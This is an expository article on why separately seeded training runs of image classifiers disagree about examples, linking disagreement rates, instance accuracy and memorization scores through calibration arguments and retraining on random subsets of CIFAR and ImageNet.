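# Disagreement between training runs on atypical and memorized examples

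## What it means for training runs to disagree about an example

Training runs disagree about an example when they produce neural networks that make different predictions for it, even though the runs share a network design, training set and training procedure and differ only in their random choices. They usually disagree on a minority of inputs. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Each copy labeled about 90% of the test photographs correctly, and the accuracies had a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point. But on average, two copies gave different labels to 10.7% of the test photographs.

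Engineers who replace one version of a model with the next call this disagreement churn. Other names are predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon effect, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) recounts, and these are used when the concern is arbitrary decisions. If a lender's model rejects an applicant whom the same model trained with different random choices would have accepted, it is hard to say what the rejection was based on.

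An input can be hard in several ways, so it is not obvious which inputs make up the minority or whether larger models shrink or enlarge it. An atypical example has a correct label but resembles few others in the training data. An ambiguous example has more than one defensible label. A mislabeled example has a wrong label. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, found all three kinds among the images that were hardest for networks to predict (the atypical ones include a burning "forest" and a fallen "bottle"). These kinds call for different remedies. *APEX* (2026), drawing on earlier work by D'souza and colleagues, treats the uncertainty around an atypical but valid example as reducible and the uncertainty from noise as irreducible.

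### Seeds, runs and held-out examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of labeled examples. One pass through the training data is an epoch. The order of the examples is also random, and training often adds more randomness through random crops and flips of the images or through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A pseudorandom generator makes all these random choices, and a number called the seed determines its output. A run is one complete training of a model from one seed.

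We can treat a training run as a random draw. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, counts the dataset, the architecture and every setting as part of the training algorithm, so the outcome depends only on the seed. The algorithm then defines a probability distribution over trained networks, and the probability that a run predicts "cat" is the share of seeds whose network predicts "cat".

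Runs with the same seed can still differ on GPUs, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, fixed the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeated runs were identical on CPUs, but on GPUs they disagreed on 3.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. "Seed" is therefore a slightly loose name for everything random in a run, but this matters little because almost any difference is enough to make two runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and got nearly as much variation as from all the other sources together. More recently, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny change to one weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same change later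 does not.

An example is held out from a model if the model's training data doesn't include it, so the same example can be held out from one model and not from another. Photographs in a benchmark's official test set are held out from every run, but a photograph from the training set can also be held out, by training a model without it.

### Why runs agree on the labels they have fitted

A run interpolates when it fits every training label, reaching 100% training accuracy. The best-known demonstration of how easily networks do this is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which describes networks that reached zero training error on images with random labels but did no better than chance on new images. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports that training accuracy with ordinary labels is usually 95 to 100%, and that the fitted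 examples usually include mislabeled images and images that show no recognizable feature of their class.

Many different functions can fit the training data perfectly yet give different outputs on other inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe this as a textbook case of a theory underdetermined by its evidence. The training algorithm selects one of these functions, depending partly on the seed.

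Here the difficulty that governs the whole subject appears. Take two runs that interpolate, and a training photograph of a cat with the recorded label "dog". Both runs predict "dog". They do so on this photograph, on the burning forest and on every other training example, because that is what interpolation means. The same conclusion follows from a bound that Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove: the disagreement between two models is at most the sum of their error rates, since wherever two predictions differ at least one of them must be wrong. Two training errors of zero leave no room for any disagreement at all. (The bound works in one direction only. Two models with many errors can still agree everywhere, if they make the same errors.)

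So comparing the final labels that interpolating runs give to memorized training examples cannot show whether the runs disagree about those examples. There are six other places to look for disagreement.

- In runs that never saw the example. One trains many models without it and compares what they predict. Most of the evidence comes from this design, and the scores defined below depend on it.
- Before training ends. One seed may lead a network to fit a label in the third epoch and another in the sixtieth, and in between the two runs disagree. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) follows the similarity between runs through the whole of training in this way. On real datasets networks learned the examples in much the same order, while on some artificial datasets the order depended on the seed.
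- In confidence. Networks output a probability for each class, and two runs can choose the same label with very different probabilities. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show this for five runs on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) likewise compares runs by the network's output before it becomes a decision.
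- On nearby inputs. Two runs may both call a training photograph a dog, while in one of them a slight alteration of the image is enough to change the answer. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped the boundaries at which predictions change and found strong similarities between runs of the same architecture.
- In internal representations, meaning the outputs of a network's intermediate layers. These can differ between networks that perform identically, as Kwok and colleagues point out.
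- In models that do not interpolate. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, report that their ImageNet models never reached 100% training accuracy, and neither did their smallest networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Such runs can disagree about training labels directly.

Runs can disagree about an example in one sense and agree in another. Runs that agree on a training example with near-certainty by the end of training may disagree sharply about it when it is left out of their training data. Runs can also differ in their internal representations without differing in their outputs. The measuring tools can add noise as well. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Paulo and Belrose of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into separate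 features. Autoencoders trained on identical data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. The seed there belongs to the autoencoder rather than the model it analyzes, so some apparent disagreement between two models could come from the tool.

### The disagreement rate of a single example

Fix an input $x$ and let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that a run predicts class $k$ for it. Two independent runs both predict $k$ with probability $p_k(x)^2$. Adding this up over the classes gives the probability that they agree, and the disagreement rate is what remains:

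$$d(x) = 1 - \sum_k p_k(x)^2 .$$

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, write the same quantity as $\sum_k p_k(x)\,(1-p_k(x))$. With two classes and a probability $q$ for one of them, it reduces to $2q(1-q)$. The rate is zero when every seed leads to the same label. With $K$ classes, it can rise to $1 - 1/K$, or 0.9 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, when the predictions are spread evenly across the classes. Its average over a test set is the churn. Some authors use the complement, such as the "self-consistency" of *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), which is the probability that two models from the same process agree on an instance, although those models also have different training sets.

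The formula never mentions the correct label. This will matter a good deal below.

$p_k(x)$ is the share of training runs whose network predicts class $k$, not the probability that any one network outputs. A single network may put 99% on "dog" even though half of all seeds produce networks that predict "cat" with equal confidence. Putting the observed shares from a handful of runs into the formula for $d(x)$ tends to underestimate disagreement, because it pairs each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. With $R$ runs, the estimate averages $(R-1)/R$ of the true value, which is a fifth too low when there are five runs. Counting only pairs of distinct runs removes this bias.

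Disagreement also depends on what differs between the runs, so this needs to be stated. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied one thing at a time. Pairs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 30.7% of test images, and pairs that differed only in the order of the data disagreed on 30.2%. Pairs with the same initial weights but separate training images disagreed on 35.4%. Most of the disagreement therefore remains when the training images are the same. A study that holds examples out by training each model on a different random subset measures the effects of the seed and the subset together.

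### Instance accuracy

Whether a run is right is often more interesting than which label it gives. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, introduced the term instance accuracy for the share of runs that predict a given example correctly. Ordinary accuracy is instead the share of examples that a given model predicts correctly.

Call it $a$. Two runs differ in correctness when the first is right and the second wrong, with probability $a(1-a)$, or the other way round, with the same probability. The total is

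$$2a(1-a),$$

which is zero at $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ and reaches its peak of 0.5 at $a = 0.5$. An example that every run gets wrong is as stable as one that every run gets right.

Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and highlights two test images that 36.2% and 60.7% of the runs classified correctly. The probability that two runs differ in correctness is 0.46 for the first image and 0.48 for the second, close to the maximum of 0.5, which occurs when half the runs are correct.

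Training runs can disagree about individual examples and still get similar benchmark scores, because gains on some examples cancel losses on others. Zhong and colleagues compared two models of the same size from BERT, a family of language models from 2018, that differed only in the seed of their last training stage. The models' predictions differed on about 8% of instances, but their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1%.

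With two classes, differing in correctness and differing in prediction are the same event. With more classes they come apart, since two runs can both be wrong and still give different answers:

$$d(x) = 2a(1-a) + \Pr[\text{both wrong, with different labels}].$$

The extra term can be large, and a study that records only right and wrong will miss it.

### The memorization score and the C-score

The standard measure of memorization compares runs that trained on an example with runs that did not. Take a training set $S$ and one of its examples, an input $x$ with the recorded label $y$. Let $S'$ be the same training set without that example. In this notation, Feldman and Zhang's score is

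$$\mathrm{mem}(x, y) = \Pr[f_S(x) = y] - \Pr[f_{S'}(x) = y],$$

where $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$ are the networks that come out of a run on $S$ and a run on $S'$, and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. The first term is the accuracy on the example when it is in the training data, and the second is the accuracy when it is left out. A score near 0 means that the other examples already suffice to predict the label. A score near 1 means that runs get the label right only if they have trained on it. If the rest of the data give no clue to a label, a network can fit that label only by storing it, and this is the sense in which the score measures memorization.

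Lukasik and colleagues list six definitions of memorization from the literature, several of which amount to interpolation. A network can interpolate its whole training set even when most of the examples have low memorization scores. In research on language models, the term usually means completing a passage exactly as it appeared in the training text.

For interpolating models the first term is 1, so the score is $m = 1-a$, where $a$ is the instance accuracy of the held-out example. Two held-out runs differ in correctness with probability $2m(1-m)$, which again peaks at $m = 0.5$. Disagreement therefore rises with memorization up to that point and then falls, at least where disagreement means one run is right and the other is wrong.

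The consistency score, or C-score, keeps only the held-out half of the comparison and varies the amount of training data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues explain it with chairs. An ordinary chair has many near neighbors with the same label, so a network that has never seen it will label it correctly even after training on little data. A rocking chair has a few supporting neighbors. An iron throne has almost none, and a network may go on getting it wrong however many other chairs it trains on. For a random training set $D$ of $n$ examples, and a model $f$ trained on it, they define

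$$C_n(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\Pr[f(x;\, D \setminus \{(x,y)\}) = y]\big], \qquad C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n[C_n(x,y)].$$

The first expression, as a function of $n$, is the example's consistency profile. The second, the C-score, averages the profile into a single number, in practice over random subsets that contain between 10% and 90% of the training set. Lukasik and colleagues note that if the subset size is fixed instead, the C-score equals the second term in the subset-based estimate of the memorization score. For interpolating models, the two scores then sum to one. When the C-score is averaged over sizes, the two are still closely related but no longer exact complements.

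Both scores compare predictions with the recorded label. Neither compares the predictions of one run with those of another.

### Four invented examples

The numbers in this table are invented to show what many runs might predict for four images held out from their training data. The memorization scores assume that runs trained on an image always fit its label.

| Image | Recorded label | Held-out predictions | Instance accuracy | Disagreement rate | Memorization score |
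|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical dog | dog | 98% dog, 2% cat | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous image | dog | 50% dog, 50% cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mislabeled cat | dog | 95% cat, 5% dog | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Rare object | its true class | 30% true class; 25%, 25% and 20% for three others | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The disagreement rate of the mislabeled cat is $1 - (0.95^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.095$. For the rare object it is $1 - (0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.04) = 0.745$.

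The cat has the highest memorization score of the four examples and almost the lowest disagreement rate. Nearly all the held-out runs classify it as a cat, but its recorded label is wrong. Correcting the label to "cat" would lower the memorization score from 0.95 to 0.05. The disagreement rate would not change, because the held-out runs were not trained on the image's label.

The rare object scores high on both measures, but counting only right and wrong answers misses part of its disagreement. Two runs differ in correctness on it with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. The remaining 0.325 of its disagreement rate comes from pairs of runs that give different wrong answers. On correctness alone, the ambiguous image, at 0.50, would look less stable than the rare object.

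A low memorization score nearly determines the disagreement rate, but a high score constrains it very little. With ten classes and interpolating runs, a score of 0.02 implies a disagreement rate of about 0.04, however the few wrong predictions are distributed. A score of 0.95 is compatible with a rate of 0.095 if all the wrong predictions fall on one class, and with a rate of 0.90 if they are spread evenly over all nine wrong classes. The C-score has the same limitation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found images that models predicted correctly less often than chance even when they trained on 90% of the data, but this low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models shared one wrong answer or had many.

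An example's type does not determine its scores either. The runs disagree about the rare object in the table because it resembles several classes about equally. If it closely resembled just one common class, the held-out runs would agree on that class, and a correctly labeled atypical image would have the same scores as the mislabeled cat.

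## Theoretical reasons to memorize rare examples and to disagree about uncertain ones

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that learners lose accuracy on new data if they don't memorize rare examples. The classical view in learning theory was that a network shouldn't fit a label that little else in the training data supports, such as the recorded label of an iron throne or a mislabeled cat, because doing so makes the model more complicated without capturing any pattern. Disagreement between runs needs a separate argument, based on calibration.

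### The cost of ignoring an example seen once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. If the subpopulation frequencies are long-tailed, each rare subpopulation is negligible, but together they make up a substantial share of the data. A training set of $n$ examples then contains many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations.

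Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$. Fitting the label of such an example can improve predictions for its whole subpopulation and so lower the error on new data by around $1/n$. Other singletons are outliers, so rare that the learner will almost never see another like them, and fitting them gains practically nothing. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it has to fit the outliers too or it will miss the examples worth fitting.

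One of Feldman's examples has $n/2$ subpopulations of frequency $1/n$ and $n^2/2$ subpopulations of frequency $1/n^2$, so each group supplies half of the data. A training set then contains about $0.18n$ singletons from the more frequent group and $0.5n$ from the rarer one. A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the rarer singletons and lose at most $1/n$ in accuracy. Without that knowledge, it can't tell which singletons are valuable, and only roughly a quarter of them are.

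In the formal model there are $N$ points, each standing for a subpopulation with a single label. Each point gets a random frequency from a known list, and rescaling makes the frequencies sum to one. The learner doesn't know which point got which frequency. Let $\mathrm{err}(A)$ be the expected error of a learning algorithm $A$ on new data, averaged over the random frequencies, labels and training sets. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error that any algorithm can achieve, and $u_1$ the number of singletons in the training set that the trained model gets wrong. Then

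$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[u_1], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen point. (The full theorem has a similar term for points seen twice, three times and so on.)

A point of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the coefficient $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a point given that it has appeared exactly once. A model that gets such a point wrong will be wrong every time the point appears again, which happens on average in a fraction $\tau_1$ of new draws.

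Feldman works out the size of the effect for $n = N = 50{,}000$, where $n$ matches the size of CIFAR-10's training set and frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common point has a frequency proportional to $1/i$). About 17% of the training examples (8,500) are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Getting every singleton wrong would therefore lower accuracy by $0.17 \times 0.47$, or 8 percentage points. A learner that guesses at random among ten classes gets nine-tenths of them wrong and loses about 7 points, on top of the 15% error of the best possible learner. With two classes, it loses 4 points on top of 8.5%. The rarest point has a frequency of only $0.09/n$, so assuming that every singleton is that rare would underestimate the loss about fivefold.

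The result requires the tail to have enough weight at frequencies near $1/n$. Without such frequencies, $\tau_1$ is negligible, even if the training set contains many singletons.

Labels can also be wrong. If a singleton's recorded label is still the most likely to be correct, by a margin $\kappa$ over the next most likely label, then leaving the singleton unfitted raises the expected error by $\kappa\tau_1$. The learner should therefore fit it, even though some such labels will be wrong. This doesn't justify memorizing the mislabeled cat, because the learner can infer the correct label from the many other cats in the training set, and fitting the wrong one can do harm.

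The theorem is hard to apply to photographs because exactly the same photograph almost never appears twice. Any learner could be changed to misclassify exactly its training images, and its error on new images would hardly change. Feldman therefore adds an assumption called coupling, which means that a model's prediction for one member of a subpopulation correlates with its predictions for the others. Feldman shows that coupling holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated. For deep networks there is only a plausibility argument, based on their resemblance to nearest-neighbor rules and linear classifiers.

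Differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit the influence of any single example and so prevent a model from memorizing individual labels, provides some indirect evidence. In results that Feldman cites, private training reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, while ordinary training of the same models reached 92.8%. Private training may also lower accuracy in other ways, so the failure to memorize rare examples may not explain the whole ten-point gap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts Feldman and Zhang's retraining experiments as empirical support but considers it unclear how far theoretical settings of this kind apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also helps models combine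 rare features.

### Memorization without disagreement

Feldman's theorem is about how much error an algorithm makes and doesn't imply that different runs will behave differently around a rare example. The best algorithm in the proof gives every training point its recorded label and every other point the label that is most probable given the data. It memorizes every label that can't be predicted from the other data, but apart from ties its output doesn't depend on the random seed, so its runs agree even about points that are missing from the training set.

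Learners with the same error rate can differ in how often their runs disagree, most clearly when two labels are equally likely. For held-out points that are equally likely to be a cat or a dog, one learner might always answer "cat" while another picks an answer at random in each run. Both are wrong half the time, so the theorem ranks them equally. But two runs of the first learner never disagree on these points, while two runs of the second disagree half the time.

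They also differ in whether the share of runs that answer "cat" matches the share of points that are cats. Half of these points are cats, and half of the random learner's runs answer "cat", but all of the other learner's runs do.

### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

An ensemble is a set of runs considered together. It is calibrated if the share of runs that predict a label matches how often that label is correct. In the notation used above, where $p_k(x)$ is the share of runs that predict class $k$ for the input $x$, the condition is

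$$\Pr\left[\,Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q\,\right] = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Jordan gives an illustration: of the test images that 30 to 40% of runs classify as cats, 30 to 40% really are cats.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that if an ensemble is calibrated, the average disagreement rate between its members equals their average test error. This is surprising because two networks that each have an error rate of $\epsilon$ could disagree at any rate from zero to $2\epsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate data disagree at a rate close to $\epsilon$. Jiang and colleagues found the same for networks trained on the same data with different seeds, though the match was less exact.

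With two classes, the proof takes a few lines. Collect all the examples for which 60% of runs predict "1". By calibration, 60% of these examples really have the label "1". A run is wrong with probability 0.4 on the examples labeled "1" and 0.6 on those labeled "0", so its error rate on the collection is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48.$$

Two runs disagree when one predicts "1" and the other "0", which also has probability $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. If the share is $q$ instead of 60%, both quantities are $2q(1-q)$, and averaging over all values of $q$ extends the equality to the whole test set. With more classes, both quantities become the average of $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$. The equality holds because, within the collection, the true labels have the same distribution as the predictions of one more run, so checking a run against the labels is statistically the same as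 checking it against another run.

Disagreement equals error on average over the collection, but usually not for individual examples. Every example in the collection has a disagreement rate of 0.48, but its error rate is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on its label. Nakkiran and Bansal found many examples with more disagreement than error and many with more error than disagreement, and these differences roughly cancel. This rules out a simpler explanation, in which every run gets the easy examples right and guesses uniformly among the classes on the rest, because disagreement and error would then be equal for each example.

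If calibration holds, runs disagree on examples whose labels are uncertain given what the runs have learned. The uncertainty may come from an ambiguous image or from a rare object with little relevant training data, and the formula treats both cases the same way. Runs hardly disagree on a rare example if they can predict its label correctly and confidently from the other data.

Calibrated runs can also make the same mistake with high confidence, but only as often as their confidence implies. In a world with only cats and dogs, the mislabeled cat belongs to the images that 95% of held-out runs call cats, and calibration requires 5% of those images to be labeled "dog". The runs' error rate is 0.95 on the images labeled "dog" and 0.05 on the others, which averages out to 0.095, the same as the disagreement rate on each image in the group.

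Feldman notes that the memorization score, averaged over examples and training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. For runs that interpolate, that gap is the test error. If such runs are also calibrated, their average disagreement rate equals their test error, and so equals their average memorization score. Equal averages are not evidence that the same examples score high on both measures. The mislabeled cat has a memorization score of 0.95 but a disagreement rate of 0.095.

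In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) compared two quantities for each example. One was the variance of the networks' output probabilities between runs, and the other was the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction lies from the correct label. On correctly classified test images the two were nearly proportional. In each of four combinations of network and dataset, a straight-line fit between their logarithms explained at least 97.7% of the variation. On misclassified images the squared bias was larger than the variance, as one would expect if runs share some of their errors. Calibration explains only part of this pattern. The paper's proof equates the two quantities on average over the labels an input might have, and only when each network is almost certain of its answer. The ImageNet networks also differed in both their resampled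 training data and their initial weights, so the variance measured there isn't due to the seed alone.

### Why calibrated runs must vary

Jordan turned the calibration argument into a proof that test scores have to vary between runs. Suppose that a share $q$ of runs predicts "1" for an example. Whether a run gets the example right is then a biased coin flip with variance $q(1-q)$, whatever the true label is. Calibration makes the average error $2q(1-q)$, which is exactly twice as much. For a two-class task and a test set of $n$ examples, it follows that

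$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{variance of the test error between runs}\right] = \frac{\mathrm{err}}{2n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) V,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the average error rate and $V$ is the variance between runs of the true error rate, the one that an unlimited supply of test data would reveal. Since $V$ can't be negative, calibrated runs that make any errors at all must get varying scores on a finite test set. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

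Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. Without the $V$ term, which is small in practice, the formula predicted the observed variation almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). For $k$ classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound on the variance, $\mathrm{err}/(nk)$. On ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10, this bound gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, half of what Jordan observed across repeated training runs.

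Disagreement is unavoidable for a calibrated ensemble, but some learners make errors with almost no disagreement between runs. A linear model trained with a convex loss has a single best solution, which every run approaches, and Jordan measured a standard deviation below 0.01 points for one such model on CIFAR-10. Its runs make nearly the same mistakes, so they can't form a calibrated ensemble.

Training many neural networks and taking their majority answer also removes most of the disagreement. In the 60% example, the majority always answers "1", so it is wrong 40% of the time instead of 48%, and a second large ensemble would almost certainly give the same answer. The majority answer is also closer than a single run to the optimal rule in Feldman's proof. So disagreement between calibrated runs tracks real uncertainty, but a good learner's runs don't have to disagree when the answer is uncertain.

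### Where the calibration assumption fails

Neither Jordan nor Jiang and colleagues explain why ensembles of neural networks should be calibrated; they assume it and check it. The assumption holds less well for runs that share their training data, which matter most here. In the experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed less often than they erred (30.7% against 33.7%), and so did networks that differed only in data order. These runs shared more of their mistakes than they would if the ensemble were calibrated. Networks trained on separate images disagreed slightly more often than they erred (35.4% against 34.1%).

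Under another theorem in the same work, such a gap can never exceed the ensemble's calibration error. This error is the sum, over all levels of $q$, of the differences between the share of runs and how often they are right. For the runs that shared their data, the calibration error was about 0.10, so the theorem allowed a gap of ten points, but the actual gap was three.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the equality between disagreement and test error follows almost entirely from calibration. If the true labels were distributed according to the share of an ensemble's runs that predict each class, the runs would be wrong exactly as often as they disagree. The disagreement rate is therefore the error rate implied by the ensemble's own predictions, and the equality means little more than that this estimate is right on average.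 Jiang and colleagues proposed using disagreement to estimate error without labels, but checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question requires labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether one can assume calibration. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. Calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10, and on both test sets it deteriorated as they included examples with more disagreement. This is a problem for any account of contested examples, because the assumption of calibration is weakest where the networks disagree most. Test error still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, which Kirsch and Gal say the calibration measures don't explain.

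After reading a preprint of the note, Jiang and colleagues conceded in their final version that checking calibration in an unfamiliar setting requires labeled data, which their method was meant to avoid. They maintain that calibration seems safe to assume when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Their results under distribution shift were mixed. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, pretrained networks approximately satisfied the equality for most pairings of training and test style. The equality failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

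The circularity matters less when asking which examples runs disagree about, since researchers who study benchmarks have the labels and can check. Kirsch and Gal also observe in the note that the disagreement rate reflects overall uncertainty, which mixes a model's ignorance with ambiguity in the data. This matters more here, because we can't tell from a high rate alone whether an example is rare or ambiguous.

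### What the arguments predict for larger models

If small and large models are both calibrated, average disagreement falls exactly as fast as test error. For example, if error drops from 10% to 5%, so does disagreement. Error and disagreement both remain where labels are inherently ambiguous.

Only the average has to behave this way. Suppose that 5% of a small model's runs get a difficult two-class example right, and 50% of a larger model's runs do. The larger model is much more accurate on this example, but its disagreement rate is 0.5, compared with 0.095 for the small model.

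The prediction doesn't seem to hold for the smallest networks. Chen and colleagues varied the size of their CIFAR-10 networks and found the close match between variance and squared bias only in large ones. As the networks grew, the average bias fell steadily, but the average variance first rose and then fell.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* reaches a different prediction from a different starting point. It concerns numerical outputs, such as a predicted probability, and measures the disagreement $D$ between two networks by the average squared difference of their outputs. Averaging two networks' outputs always reduces their mean squared error by $D/4$, relative to the mean of their separate errors. The average of two networks of size $n$ is itself a network of size $2n$. So if networks of size $2n$ can't do much better than networks of size $n$, two good networks of size $n$ can't be far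 apart:

$$D \;\le\; 4\left(R_n - R_{2n} + \varepsilon\right),$$

where $R_n$ is the lowest error achievable at size $n$ and $\varepsilon$ is how far the two networks may fall short of it. The error itself can stay high. If the achievable error approaches its floor as a power law, $n^{-\gamma}$, the part of the bound that depends on size shrinks at the same rate. The exponents that the paper quotes for large networks, 0.05 to 0.5, leave a lot open: halving that part takes a fourfold increase in size at one end of the range and a millionfold increase at the other.

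These predictions conflict less than they seem to. For an input whose label is "1" 60% of the time, two networks may both output a probability of 0.6. They then agree on the answer "1", which is wrong 40% of the time. Here each network's output expresses the uncertainty. In a calibrated ensemble of the kind that Jiang and colleagues describe, the uncertainty appears as disagreement between networks, with 60% of the runs answering "1" and the rest answering "0". A small $D$ also does not guarantee that the predicted labels agree, because outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The bound also requires networks that are close to the best possible for their size on new data. Networks that fit every training label with near-certainty may be far from that, in which case $\varepsilon$ is large and the bound is weak.

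The calibration argument is uninformative for training examples whose labels every run has fitted, because error and disagreement are both zero on those examples and so are trivially equal.

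## Retraining on random subsets to find which examples are memorized

Measuring memorization scores directly requires leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times. For a training set of 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1, that takes about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang found a way to estimate all the scores from a few thousand runs. Two other groups used similar collections of runs to study how well networks predict held-out examples and how much the networks agree on those examples.

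### Using every model to score every example

The method has four steps.

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this with new subsets. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 2,000 for ImageNet.
3. For each training example, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that didn't.
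4. Subtract the second group's accuracy on the example from the first group's.

The saving comes from the third step, because every network provides evidence about every example. Each CIFAR-100 image was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of about 1,200. With $t$ networks, and $p$ the smaller of the two groups' shares (here 0.3), Feldman and Zhang prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{estimation error})^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)\,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-pt/16}.$$

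The typical error of a score is therefore at most 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Versions that use less compute are less precise. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, used 250 networks and 50% subsets, for which the same bound is about 0.13. That is precise enough to compare large groups of images, but not to rank two images with similar scores.

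The estimates apply to networks trained on 70% of the data, which are less accurate than networks trained on all of it. Feldman and Zhang used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, which reached 72.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained on the subsets and about 76% when trained on the full dataset. For networks that fit their training labels, the average memorization score roughly equals the error on held-out images, so the smaller training sets raise it from about 0.24 to about 0.28. Larger subsets would reduce this effect, but each example would then be left out of fewer training runs.

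Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that cut training time by a factor of 720. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. The shortcut found 38 images with a score above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so no image was fully held out. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in those earlier layers.

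### Which images have high scores

The 18,099 images make up 36% of the CIFAR-100 training set. On ImageNet, about 32% of images score 0.3 or more. Memorization matters much less on MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit.

Images with scores near 0 are mostly clear, typical members of their class. Those with scores near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled, and a high score doesn't show which of these an image is. Feldman and Zhang judged this by looking at the images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* reports a more controlled check on a dataset of digits in which some kinds of 9 were deliberately rare. It scored the 9s with 100 networks, using training loss instead of accuracy, and each of the ten most memorized 9s appeared exactly once in the training set.

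Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorized images therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than random ones, even though some were mislabeled.

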